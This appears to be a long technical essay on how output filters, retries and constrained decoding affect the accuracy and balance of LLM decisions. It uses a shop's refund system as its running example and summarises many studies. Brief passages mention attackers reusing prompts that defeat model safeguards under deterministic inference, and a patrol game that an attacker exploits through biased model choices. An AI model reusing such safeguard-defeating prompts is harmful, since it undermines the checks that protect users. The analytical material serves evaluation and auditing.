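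To check whether a filter hides errors, researchers used short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The filter was the benchmarks' own unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The researchers then used a much larger set of tests to determine which of the accepted programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

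Weaker models produced false accepts at higher rates. Even with unlimited attempts, some would be less accurate than GPT-4o was with one. These models are old, but the limit on accuracy follows from arithmetic and applies to any model with an imperfect filter.

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best limit on the number of attempts. They scored each correct answer as 1, each task without an accepted answer as 0, and each false accept as a negative number. When a false accept scored −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing was free. The share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models. The researchers could not explain this difference.

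The share rises even though retries on any one request are equally reliable, because the easy requests pass early and the later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model that has two kinds of task. With the values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the model is right 87% of the time on those, against 13% on the hard ones. Correct answers always pass, and wrong ones pass 25% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule after each rejection gives these results:

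| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

By the third attempt, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the accuracy of its accepted answers would be above *loss*/(*loss* + *gain*), where *loss* is the harm from accepting a wrong answer and *gain* is the benefit of accepting a correct one, both compared with using the fallback. If a wrong refund decision costs the shop four times what a right one saves, the threshold is 80%. In this example, accepted answers are 84% accurate on the first attempt but only 58% on the second, so the shop would do better to send a request to a person after one rejection than to use the four attempts allowed earlier.

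### More attempts, more false accepts

Human checks of accepted outputs show the same pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a common way of producing training data, in which a model generates several solutions to a mathematics problem and an automatic check selects which ones to learn from. They grouped problems by how many samples it took to get a solution that passed, after smaller numbers of samples had produced only failures. Human experts and two language models then re-examined a random selection of the passing solutions.

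| Who judged the accepted solutions | Wrong after 2 attempts | Wrong after 3–4 | Wrong after 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DS-R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 10% | 13% |

According to the paper, heavy sampling selects for "lucky guesses", which reach the correct answer through broken logic. The error rates would probably be lower if only the answer mattered. Both language models found at most about half as many errors as the experts, so anyone who uses a model to audit accepted outputs could seriously underestimate the error rate.

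Rao and colleagues also derive the trend mathematically. They assume that correct solutions always pass and that wrong ones pass with probability *e*. If one in *N* outputs for a given request passes, their definitions imply that the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong is *e*(*N* − 1)/(1 − *e*). With *e* at 10%, this is 11% when half of the outputs pass, 33% when a quarter do, and 78% when an eighth do. When only a tenth pass, every accepted output is wrong, because wrong outputs alone would pass at that rate. A low pass rate is therefore a warning sign, and the shop can calculate it from its log without knowing any right answers.

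### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement between runs also helps to identify wrong answers. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, gave 130 prompts to each of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for 520 combinations of prompt and model. They sampled five responses per combination at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common answer. When all five responses agreed, that answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5%). When at least one response differed, the most common answer was wrong in 61 of 99 cases (61.6%).

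A system that answered only when all five agreed would have answered 81% of the cases, with an accuracy of 90.5%. If it had answered every case, its accuracy would have been about 81%. But 40 of the 101 errors occurred when all five agreed, so this method can't detect them.

The signal may also be weaker for refunds than these totals suggest. Some of the prompts gave instructions that code can check, such as writing a sentence without any digits. By the paper's accuracy figures, 30 of the 101 errors were failures to follow such instructions, which a rule-based filter could have caught without repeated runs. Arana and colleagues measure the signal by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The signal scored 0.96 for the checkable instructions, but only 0.68 for school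 mathematics and 0.66 for multiple-choice questions. Refund decisions are more like the multiple-choice questions, since no rule can tell which of the permitted answers is right.

Filtering can reduce the disagreement between runs that signals errors, while making decisions worse. Suppose a request should be approved, but the model approves it in 40% of runs and denies it in 60%. Five unfiltered runs would disagree 91% of the time. Suppose also that the rules pass 95% of the denials but only 20% of the approvals, because the model often gives "zip sticks" as the reason instead of "faulty". After filtering, the share of wrong decisions rises from 60% to 88%, but five runs disagree only 48% of the time.

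### Which security findings recur

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models report the same security flaws each time they scan the same code. They ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. They compared the results with the 44 findings of Snyk Code, a conventional scanner that applies fixed rules and gives the same result every time.

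| How often a finding appeared | Findings that matched Snyk Code | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| In all five runs | 134 of 158 (84.8%) | 22 of 161 (13.7%) |
| In only one run | not reported | 80 of 161 (49.7%) |

Keeping only the findings that appeared in all five runs would raise the share that match Snyk Code from 50% to 86%, but it would also discard 24 matching findings. There are several reasons to be cautious about treating this increase as strong evidence that real flaws recur and false alarms don't.

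Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code, the scanner that supplied the reference findings, so the company has a commercial interest in the comparison. They acknowledge that a match with Snyk Code does not prove that a finding is correct. The counting also favors the matching findings. A model got credit for a matching finding if it reported the right type of flaw anywhere in the project, but any other finding counted as recurring only if it named the same type, file and line. This difference may explain part of the gap between 84.8% and 13.7%.

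Findings that don't match Snyk Code's aren't necessarily false either. In one project, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. Snyk Code, the researchers' own product, did not report this flaw, but they think it is probably real. In another project, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw in a function that only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there was nothing to attack. Telling the two findings apart required inspecting the code, because both appeared in every run.

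Models can also miss the same flaws every time. On the largest project, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting was perfectly stable over five runs and had the best F1 score of the five configurations, but that score was only 40%. F1 combines the share of reference flaws found with the share of reports that match a reference flaw. The model missed every flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Similarly, all six models missed the flaw in one WordPress plugin in every run.

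### Right verdicts with flawed reasoning

Checking only the decision can also miss errors in the explanation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses memory after releasing it. A model correctly reported this type of flaw but gave the wrong location, because an outdated comment said that an earlier function releases the memory. Someone who relied on the explanation would repair the wrong line.

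To find such errors on a large scale, Hu and colleagues had six models write their reasoning as a structured record of the variables, memory operations, execution paths and verdict. Their system, VERA, checked each record for internal consistency and against the program, mostly using fixed code. They ran it on pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair containing a flawed function and its repaired version, and compared the records behind right and wrong verdicts.

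| Problem in the reasoning | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables or operations don't match the program | 51% | 48% |
| Refers to an execution path it never declared | 23% | 22% |
| Leaves out steps | 31% | 31% |
| Memory changes state in ways the program doesn't support | 39% | 39% |
| The verdict doesn't follow from the reasoning | 64% | 59% |

The reasoning was flawed as often for right verdicts as for wrong ones, so a filter that rejected flawed reasoning would do little to improve accuracy. If it rejected every record whose verdict doesn't follow from the reasoning, 36% of right verdicts and 41% of wrong ones would pass. By the formula above, if accuracy were 60% before filtering, it would fall to 57%.

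The paper also reports a manual audit of free-form explanations, in which about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. That figure is hard to reconcile with the breakdown by model, in which unverifiable claims appeared in 19% to 34% of responses and only one of the four models regularly cited outside facts, 61% of which were wrong. The comparison of structured records is stronger evidence, although it covers only five types of memory and resource flaws.

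Agreement between different models did not prevent errors. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models examined, 103 were safe but every model labeled them vulnerable, and another 37 had a real flaw that every model missed. Hu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to code that merely resembles a known flaw.

In the shop example, a model that approves the jacket refund for no good reason can still write "faulty" and pass the third rule. The model may also correctly deny a refund but give the customer a false explanation, which matters if they appeal.

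### The case against deterministic inference

Repeated runs can reveal disagreement only if the model's outputs can vary. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making models deterministic for this reason. They say that a language model computes a distribution over possible outputs, and that fixing one output for each prompt conceals the rest. They are responding to Thinking Machines, whose work on identical outputs starts from the view that reproducibility is "a bedrock of scientific progress".

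They report that models that look perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when someone rephrases or reorders the same instructions. Rare but dangerous responses appear only when testers draw many samples. If the model is deterministic, a tester who runs a prompt once learns nothing about how close it came to a different response. Under greedy decoding, for example, the borderline refund looks like a clear approval. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards can also rely on it to work every time.

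Operators still have good reason to want repeatable outcomes, because they have to explain decisions, reproduce faults and treat customers alike. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) make this case for security software that decides whether an AI agent may use a particular tool. Their system applies explicit logical rules, for example that no tool may both run system commands and access the network. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and an auditor can see which rule produced it.

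The results are better evidence that the rules are repeatable than that they are accurate. On 20 test scenarios, the logical rules, a conventional program with risk scores and a language model that applied the policy all made every decision correctly. When the rules judged whether 16 tools were safe to admit at all, they were right on 14 (88%) and would misjudge the same two every time.

The two positions can be combined. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging, testing whether an update has broken something, and some scientific audits. As a general aim, they prefer "distributional reproducibility", where individual runs may differ but each outcome keeps the same frequency from day to day. The shop can store its first decision on a refund and reuse it if the customer repeats the request. It can measure the model's variation in separate runs that don't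 affect anyone. Storing the decision makes the outcome repeatable for that customer, but similar cases may still get different decisions.

### An audit procedure

The audit starts from the log in the earlier pseudocode, which keeps every candidate output, including rejected ones. But the log has only one accepted decision per request, so each month the shop should also take a random sample of requests, run each one at least five times without acting on the results, and store all the responses.

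The shop can use these repeated runs to publish pairwise agreement before and after filtering on the same requests. It should also publish the raw agreement among usable outputs alone. If filtered agreement is higher than raw agreement among usable outputs, the rules are passing one decision more often than the other, and the shop needs to find out whether the decision passed more often is right.

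Agreement between runs doesn't show whether the accepted outputs are correct, so people have to label a random sample of them as right or wrong. They should judge each case before they see the model's decision, and they need evidence that the filter doesn't use. Stroebl and colleagues note that their false accepts would have been invisible if they had used the same tests to filter outputs and to measure accuracy. For the jacket, the shop could pay to have the sampled items inspected at the warehouse. The sample must include requests on which every run agreed, because that is the only way to find errors that the model repeats on every run.

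If 20 of 200 labelled decisions are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. A simple random sample will contain few decisions that took several attempts, although these are the most likely to be wrong. The shop can label 100 from each group and weight the results by the size of the group:

| Accepted on | Share of accepted decisions | Wrong among 100 labelled | Contribution to the error rate |
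|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 90% | 5 | 4.5% |
| Second attempt | 8% | 20 | 1.6% |
| Later attempts | 2% | 40 | 0.8% |
| All | 100% | | 6.9% |

In this invented example, the shop could have a person handle any request that fails twice. This would affect few customers and remove the least reliable decisions.

Staff can estimate *c* and *e* by labelling some of the rejected outputs as well as the accepted ones. Suppose they label 500 raw candidates and find that the filter passes 380 of the 400 correct ones (*c* = 0.95) and 60 of the 100 wrong ones (*e* = 0.6). The filter then raises accuracy from 80% to 86% (380 of 440), but *c*/*e* is only about 1.6. A filter with such a low ratio can do little for requests the model usually gets wrong.

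Finally, the shop should count how many requests reach the fallback, because accuracy among accepted decisions can rise just because the filter accepts fewer of them. If that accuracy rises from 90% to 94% while the share of requests sent to staff goes from 5% to 25%, the number of correct automatic decisions per 1,000 requests falls from 855 to 705. If the fallback is an automatic denial, no person has looked at the case, so staff should label a sample of those denials too.

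## Checking whether the filter shifts the decisions

A filter can change how often the shop approves refunds, even if no one intended it to. Some changes are intended, as when the third rule makes approvals rarer by rejecting late ones with the reason "wrong size", which the policy forbids. But rules can also change the balance between decisions that the policy permits. For instance, if the model makes more mistakes in approval records than in denial records, the filter will reject more approvals. An audit that looks only for errors won't reveal this shift on borderline requests, where either decision is defensible.

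### Intended and unintended shifts

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each outcome, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. With only two possible decisions, it equals the size of the change in the approval rate.

Suppose the raw outputs for one request are 40% approvals, 40% denials and 20% partial approvals, which the rules forbid. Filter A passes every approval and denial. Filter B passes 60% of the approvals and 90% of the denials. With either filter, the system samples until an output passes.

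| | Approve | Deny | Partially approve | Distance from all raw outputs | Distance from permitted raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raw outputs | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Permitted raw outputs | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| After filter A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| After filter B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both filters are 0.20 away from the full raw distribution, although only filter B has changed the balance between approvals and denials. To isolate the unintended shift, the shop should remove the forbidden outputs from the raw counts, rescale the rest to 100%, and measure each filter's distance from that adjusted distribution. If a rule forbids only some approvals, such as late ones for the wrong size, the shop should remove only those.

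### Unequal acceptance

Approvals and denials can pass the filter at different rates even if no rule mentions either decision. An approval record might need ten fields, including the amount and the payment method, while a denial needs only two. If the model fills in each field correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 60% of approvals pass (0.95¹⁰) and about 90% of denials do (0.95²).

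On a request where the model approves and denies equally often, the formula for the filtered distribution gives:

- approve: 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 40%
- deny: 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 60%

The total variation distance is half of 0.10 + 0.10, which is 0.10. One customer in ten gets a denial instead of an approval because approvals involve more paperwork.

In general, if the raw approval rate is *p*, approvals and denials pass at rates *a* and *b*, and the overall acceptance rate is *A*, the approval rate changes by:

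*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / *A*

The shift is largest on borderline requests because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*). With the same acceptance rates, filtering lowers a 90% approval rate only to 86%.

When the system resamples, the shift can't exceed the share of permitted outputs that the filter rejects, which is 25% in this example. A filter that rejects very few of them therefore can't shift decisions much overall. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) studies whether emotional stories sway models' decisions to approve or deny. It compared a fixed record format, JSON, with free text in 5,760 runs on eight models. The researchers could extract a decision from all the free-text responses and 96% of the JSON ones, so dropping the failures could have moved the overall balance of decisions by at most four percentage points. The format also made no significant difference to how much the stories influenced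 decisions. But even when few responses fail overall, the failures can be concentrated in one type of request.

### How repairs and defaults add to the shift

The final balance also depends on what the shop does with rejected outputs. Out of 1,000 responses to the evenly split request, 300 approvals and 450 denials pass, while 200 approvals and 50 denials fail. If the shop sends the failures to a person, the model approved 80% of the cases that person sees.

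Suppose instead that the shop's code repairs the failures, and that 150 of the failed approvals have no amount. The code fills in zero, then changes the decision to "deny" because a refund of zero makes no sense. It repairs the other failures without changing their decisions. The table compares this with other ways to handle rejected outputs.

| What happens to a rejected output | Approve | Deny | Distance from 50/50 |
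|---|---|---|---|
| Code corrects the fields and keeps the decision | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The system samples until an output passes | 40% | 60% | 0.10 |
| The system samples once more, then denies | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.125 |
| Code turns approvals without an amount into denials | 35% | 65% | 0.15 |
| The system denies immediately | 30% | 70% | 0.20 |

A default denial doubles the shift when the system allows no retries, because every approval that fails the filter becomes a denial. The earlier pseudocode allows four attempts, so only 0.4% of cases reach the default, and the distance stays close to 0.10.

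### Blocking tokens instead of rejecting outputs

In the earlier example, blocking the word "partially" led to a different balance of decisions than rejecting whole outputs did. Blocking tokens during generation is called masking. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that masking is common in commercial services, including OpenAI's. A shop that asks its provider for structured output may therefore be using masking without knowing it.

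A mask permits any token that could still lead to a valid text, however unlikely the model is to write that text. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show the consequence with an example adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* by Park, Wang and colleagues (2024). A model writes strings of five binary digits, and all 32 are equally likely. The rules accept 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so 17 strings are valid.

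Rejecting whole outputs leaves these 17 strings equally likely, at 1/17 (about 6%) each. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, because both digits can start a valid string. After a 0, the mask allows only zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings has a probability of 1/32. If 00000 were a denial and the others were 16 ways to write an approval, masking would raise the denial rate from 6% to 50%.

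Park and colleagues saw this happen in Mixtral 8x7B. When they asked the model for a binary string that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time, but only 30% of the time when they used masking to enforce the same 17-string format.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, give a formula for the distortion. Let *α* be the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step. Masking divides each permitted token's probability by *α*, so a complete valid text ends up with its raw probability divided by the product of all the *α* values along the way. The ratio between the probabilities of two valid texts *s* and *t* is therefore multiplied by:

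*D* = (product of *α* along *t*) / (product of *α* along *s*)

This distortion ratio is 1 if masking leaves the two texts' relative probabilities unchanged. The mask removes half of the probability at each of the last four steps of 00000, so the product is 1/16. It removes nothing for 10101, so the product is 1. The distortion ratio is therefore 16, which is why 00000 has a probability of 1/2 and 10101 has 1/32.

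The ratio can be much larger in real code. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model has to name the function that calculates the rank of a matrix. Its first choice, `matrix_rank`, no longer exists in the current version of the library. The correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has a raw probability of 19.21%, and the unrelated `matrix_power` has 0.20%. The mask permits "matrix" as the first token because some valid names start with it, but blocks "rank" after it. Masking raises the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70%, while the correct name has 20.12%. The distortion ratio between them is about 275.

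Masking can make a very unlikely output common when the model begins a text whose only permitted continuation is improbable. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that starts half of its texts with A. If the only permitted continuation after A has a probability of 0.0001, masking produces it in half of all texts, although the unmasked model would produce it in only 1 in 20,000.

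### When masking leaves the decision alone

Masking can also preserve the balance of decisions better than rejection. Suppose the model reasons in free text and then writes a record that starts with the decision. Both "approve" and "deny" can lead to a valid record, so the mask doesn't change their relative probabilities, and the later fields can't change a decision the model has already written. Masking would keep the 50/50 balance on the request with ten fields for an approval and two for a denial, whereas rejection shifts it to 40/60.

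Rejection can make a decision less likely if many of the texts that express it are invalid. Dang and colleagues call rejection unbiased because it keeps the relative probabilities of valid texts the same. The shop should therefore check the balance of decisions directly, whichever method it uses.

Researchers have also found mixed effects on accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of requesting JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it. Requesting it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points on three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking the answer generally improves it, because the mask moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones. This argument applies only when the mask leaves the reasoning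 before the answer unchanged.

The distortion accumulates when the model would rarely write the required format by itself. In a small example from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the permitted tokens never had more than 53% of the probability, and had almost none in the first few steps. Describing the format in the prompt should help, because the model then gives more probability to valid tokens before the mask applies.

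### Correcting the distortion

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the text will turn out valid if the model continues freely from there. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls this chance the survival probability. In the example with 17 strings, it is 1/16 after an opening 0 and 1 after an opening 1. The correct probabilities for the first digit are therefore in the ratio 1/16 to 1, or 1/17 for a 0 and 16/17 for a 1. Calculating the survival probability exactly for a real model would mean adding up far too many possible continuations, so researchers have looked for ways to approximate it.

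Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding, the goal of matching the model's own distribution over valid texts. Their method starts with ordinary masking. After each output, it records how much probability the model gave to invalid continuations and lowers its estimate of how likely each beginning of that output is to lead to a valid text. For example, after it produces 00000, its estimates reflect that an opening 0 rarely leads to a valid string.

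The method was tested on 36 problems with Mistral 7B, using 2,000 samples for each. It reduced the total squared error against the model's own distribution from 2.26 to 1.24 on one set of programming problems and from 1.85 to 0.80 on another. On six sentence-parsing problems, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.16. Results on single problems varied widely. On one, the method gave a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times, but on another the method gave one 69 times and masking 363 times. Some distributions had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

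*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov-chain sampling, which starts from one masked output and repeatedly proposes another to replace it. In the simplest version, the chance of accepting a replacement is the product of *α* for the new output divided by the product for the current one, capped at 1. In the 17-string example, a chain at 00000 always accepts a string that starts with 1, while a chain at 10101 accepts 00000 one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step, 7% after five and 5.9% after ten, which is almost exactly 1/17.

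Each step of this version requires a whole new response. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, ten steps reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, to about a fifth of its value under masking. Versions that rewrote only the end of the output roughly halved it. Rejection would have been impractical for one task, writing test files for a database program, because only 2 of 500 raw outputs were valid.

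Özgü and colleagues' system, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. Masking software already contains a parser, which tracks a text's progress through the required format. SHIM trains a small statistical model to estimate the survival probability from the parser's state and the candidate token. Training requires 1,000 ordinary outputs per format and at most five minutes of fitting. The table averages their results over 14 formats for short logical formulas.

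| Method | KL divergence from the correct distribution | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| Park and colleagues' method, 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression version | 0.04 | 2.52 |

SHIM was closer than masking to the correct distribution on 12 of the 14 formats. On database queries, it was closer in three of only four cases. The comparison puts Park and colleagues' method at a disadvantage, because that method needs far more than 100 samples and Özgü and colleagues found that longer runs took too much computation. In a smaller test of running time alone, Markov-chain sampling took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM for each valid output. The exact method from Parys and colleagues took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid output.

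These corrections require access to token probabilities during generation, so most organizations that rent a model can't use them. They are also designed to produce the same distribution of outputs as rejection. If approvals are more likely than denials to contain mistakes, even a perfect correction could still shift a 50/50 balance of approvals and denials to 40/60.

### Testing for a shift

To test for a shift, the shop can run the filter over its logged outputs, so that the raw and filtered distributions come from the same samples. The test has four steps:

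1. Take stored repeated runs of many requests, and remove the unusable and forbidden outputs.
2. For each request, count the approvals and denials, and how many of each pass.
3. Calculate the raw and filtered approval rates for each request, apply the fallback where nothing passes, and average each rate over all requests.
4. Compare the acceptance rates of approvals and denials on requests where both occur, first overall and then for each group of cases.

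The shop should not pool the accepted outputs from all requests, because the pooled approval rate can change even when no customer's decision does. Suppose the model always approves one request and always denies another, and the shop samples the same number of outputs for each. If half of the approvals and all of the denials pass the filter, the pooled approval rate falls from 50% to 33%. In practice, the system would resample until an approval passed, so both customers would get the same decisions as without the filter.

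Groups matter because opposite shifts in different groups can cancel out. In the next example, the shop has equal numbers of domestic and foreign orders, and the model is evenly split on every request.

| Orders | Approvals that pass | Denials that pass | Approval rate before | Approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 90% | 75% | 50% | 54.5% |
| Foreign | 60% | 75% | 50% | 44.4% |
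| All | 75% | 75% | 50% | 49.5% |

The overall figures don't show the 10-point gap between domestic and foreign customers. The cause could be a rule for amounts that doesn't recognise some foreign currency formats. A shop that checks many groups should confirm any difference on new data, since when there is no real difference, about one in 20 tests at the usual 5% level still gives a false alarm.

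Testing stored outputs also takes far fewer samples than comparing two separate sets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% level with independent samples, each set needs about:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a change from 50% to 40% takes 384 samples per set, or about 400. But when both distributions come from the same outputs, the shop can directly compare how often the filter accepts approvals and how often it accepts denials. The table shows how many samples each approach needs for an evenly split request.

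| Acceptance of approvals and denials | Resulting shift | Separate sets: decisions per set | Same outputs: candidates per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 10 points | 384 | 29 |
| 80% and 90% | 2.9 points | about 4,500 | 196 |
| 85% and 90% | 1.4 points | about 19,000 | 682 |

These numbers assume independent samples. If the shop repeatedly runs a small number of requests, it needs more samples, because failures tend to cluster.

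The shop still needs separate sets to test masking, or retries that include an error message, because both change what the model writes and so can't be tested on stored text. It should send the same requests through each version and plan for at least 400 decisions per version.

A shift may be an improvement if the rejected approvals are wrong more often than the accepted ones. The shop can check this with the labelled sample from the audit. If they aren't wrong more often, the shop can keep the decision from the first usable response and have the model rewrite only the other fields, so that the number of fields no longer affects the balance of decisions.

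### Decisions that ought to be random

Some decisions should vary between runs. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De et al., 2026) describes a game in which a model patrols four servers, A to D, inspecting one at a time. An attacker who has watched the model's past choices attacks one server and succeeds if the model doesn't inspect it. The model's best strategy is to choose each server with probability 1/4, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. If the choices are uneven, the attacker picks the server the model inspects least and succeeds with probability 1 minus that server's share of inspections.

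The researchers told the models to choose each server with equal probability and ran the prompt 1,024 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70.0% of the time, B 29.7%, A 0.2% and D 0.1%, so an attacker who chose D would succeed 99.9% of the time. The attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In related tests, where models had to pick numbers at random, changing the temperature did not solve the problem. The models did better when the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1 and they only had to convert it into a choice. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this well enough to pass a statistical test for an even spread over ten digits.

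Gu and colleagues didn't test filters, but the formulas above suggest what one would do. This is an inference, not a measured result. A rule that accepts any of the four letters would leave the bias unchanged. Rules that narrow the choice would help the attacker, even if the model chose evenly to begin with:

- If reports on server D need more fields and pass 60% of the time, against 90% for the others, D's share falls from 25% to 18%. The attacker's success rate rises from 75% to 82%.
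- If a rule forbids inspecting D, an attack on D always succeeds.
- If a rule forbids inspecting the same server twice in a row, an attacker who saw the last inspection can safely attack that server.

Majority voting would make an existing bias worse. A vote over five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's outputs would select C about 84% of the time and almost never A or D. Pairwise agreement would rise from 0.58 to about 0.73, although the best strategy's agreement is only 0.25.

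Ordinary code can pick the server at random without calling a model. The shop should use the same approach to choose which refund requests to audit.

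## What repeated-run experiments have found

The formulas above predict that a filter makes decisions more consistent when unusable outputs cause much of the disagreement, or when a rule concerns the decision itself. Testing this requires running real systems many times on the same inputs. Four preprints from 2026 do so at least ten times with systems that combine a model and fixed rules. None of them isolates the effect of rejecting an output and sampling again, because their rules instead hold an agent to a fixed series of steps, turn a model's claims or answers into a decision, or determine which pieces of code a model examines.

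### Holding an agent to fixed steps

An agent is a system in which a model uses software tools to work through a task in several steps. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) tested agents on two invented tasks. One was to calculate the expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had deliberately invalid data. The other was to classify the ten clauses of a contract by their keywords. Each task had a known correct result and the same four steps: load the data, check it, calculate or classify, and write a report.

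In the baseline version, the agent chose its own steps and tools. A second version added a "harness", which fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, checked the form of each tool's output, and retried a failed step a limited number of times before stopping the run. A third version also required the model to write a plan listing each step and its tool before the first tool call, and code rejected any plan that didn't match the fixed steps.

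Dhage ran each version 100 times on each task with two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, at a fixed low temperature. The reproducibility rate is the share of runs whose complete record, including the plan, exactly matches the most common record.

| Task and model | Baseline | Harness | Harness with checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
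| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The harness without the plan check raised the rate for Gemma on the loans, lowered it for both models on the contract, and made no significant difference for Qwen on the loans. Dhage treats the first three changes as statistically significant, but in an ordinary two-sided comparison of the proportions, only Gemma's decline on the contract is significant at the usual 5% level, with a *p*-value of about 0.01. The same comparison gives about 0.07 for Gemma's improvement on the loans and 0.08 for Qwen's decline on the contract, where the paper reports 0.006 and 0.038.

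### A score that tracked the wording of plans

To find out why the harness had such mixed effects, Dhage compared the parts of each record separately. Among successful runs, the tool calls, steps and final outputs were nearly identical with or without the harness, but the plans varied. In the first two versions, the model described its plan in free text, and two runs counted as different even if the only difference was that one wrote "load_document" and the other "Load Document". The rate therefore depended mostly on how often the model used its most common phrasing, and Dhage attributes the changes in both directions to chance variation in the wording.

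The rise to between 98% and 100% also comes from the way the system recorded plans. Once a plan passed the check, the system logged a standardised list of steps and tools instead of the model's own words. With four steps in a fixed order and one tool for each, only one list can pass, so every successful run logged the same plan. This would remove the variation in wording even if the model's behavior hadn't changed. A fairer comparison would have converted the free-text plans from the other two versions to the same standard form and recalculated their rates.

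The paper's abstract also overstates the result. It gives a reproducibility rate of 1.000 for all four combinations of task and model, but the results table gives 0.980 for Qwen on the loan task. The table is more reliable because the text explains the shortfall. In two of the 100 runs, Qwen failed to call a required tool even after using all its retries.

Mandl and colleagues cite the study as evidence that checking plans made most configurations fully reproducible. They describe the score correctly, but the calculated losses and the clause categories had varied little to begin with. In the baseline and the plain harness, between 97% and 100% of runs completed the task correctly, so a filter had little inconsistency in the decisions to remove. Dhage also points out that the study included no tasks that require judgement, where the shop's decisions vary most.

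The plan check made Qwen's runs 14% to 25% faster than the baseline and Gemma's 41% to 47% slower. Dhage suspects that Gemma's plans failed the check more often, but did not count the retries.

### Scoring a model's claims with fixed rules

Fixed code can also make the decision itself, using claims that a model supplies. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) compared this approach with asking the model directly for a verdict in malware triage, which means deciding whether an unfamiliar program is likely to be harmful. Both methods used the same evidence about each file, such as the system functions it calls and the text it contains.

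In the direct method, the model labelled the file as benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown. In the claims method, the model listed claims about the file and gave each one a category and a severity from 1 to 5. Fixed code then multiplied each claim's category weight by its severity factor, added up the results and compared the total with two cut-offs.

Suppose the model GLM-5.2 makes two claims about a file. The first, about suspicious system functions, has a weight of 2.2. The model rates it severity 3, which multiplies the weight by 1, so it adds 2.2 points. The second, about a network address, has a weight of 1.0. The model rates it severity 2, which multiplies the weight by 0.75, so it adds 0.75 points. The total of 2.95 is below GLM-5.2's lower cut-off of 3.025, so the code labels the file benign. If the model rates the network claim severity 3 in another run, the total is 3.2 and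 the same code labels the file suspicious.

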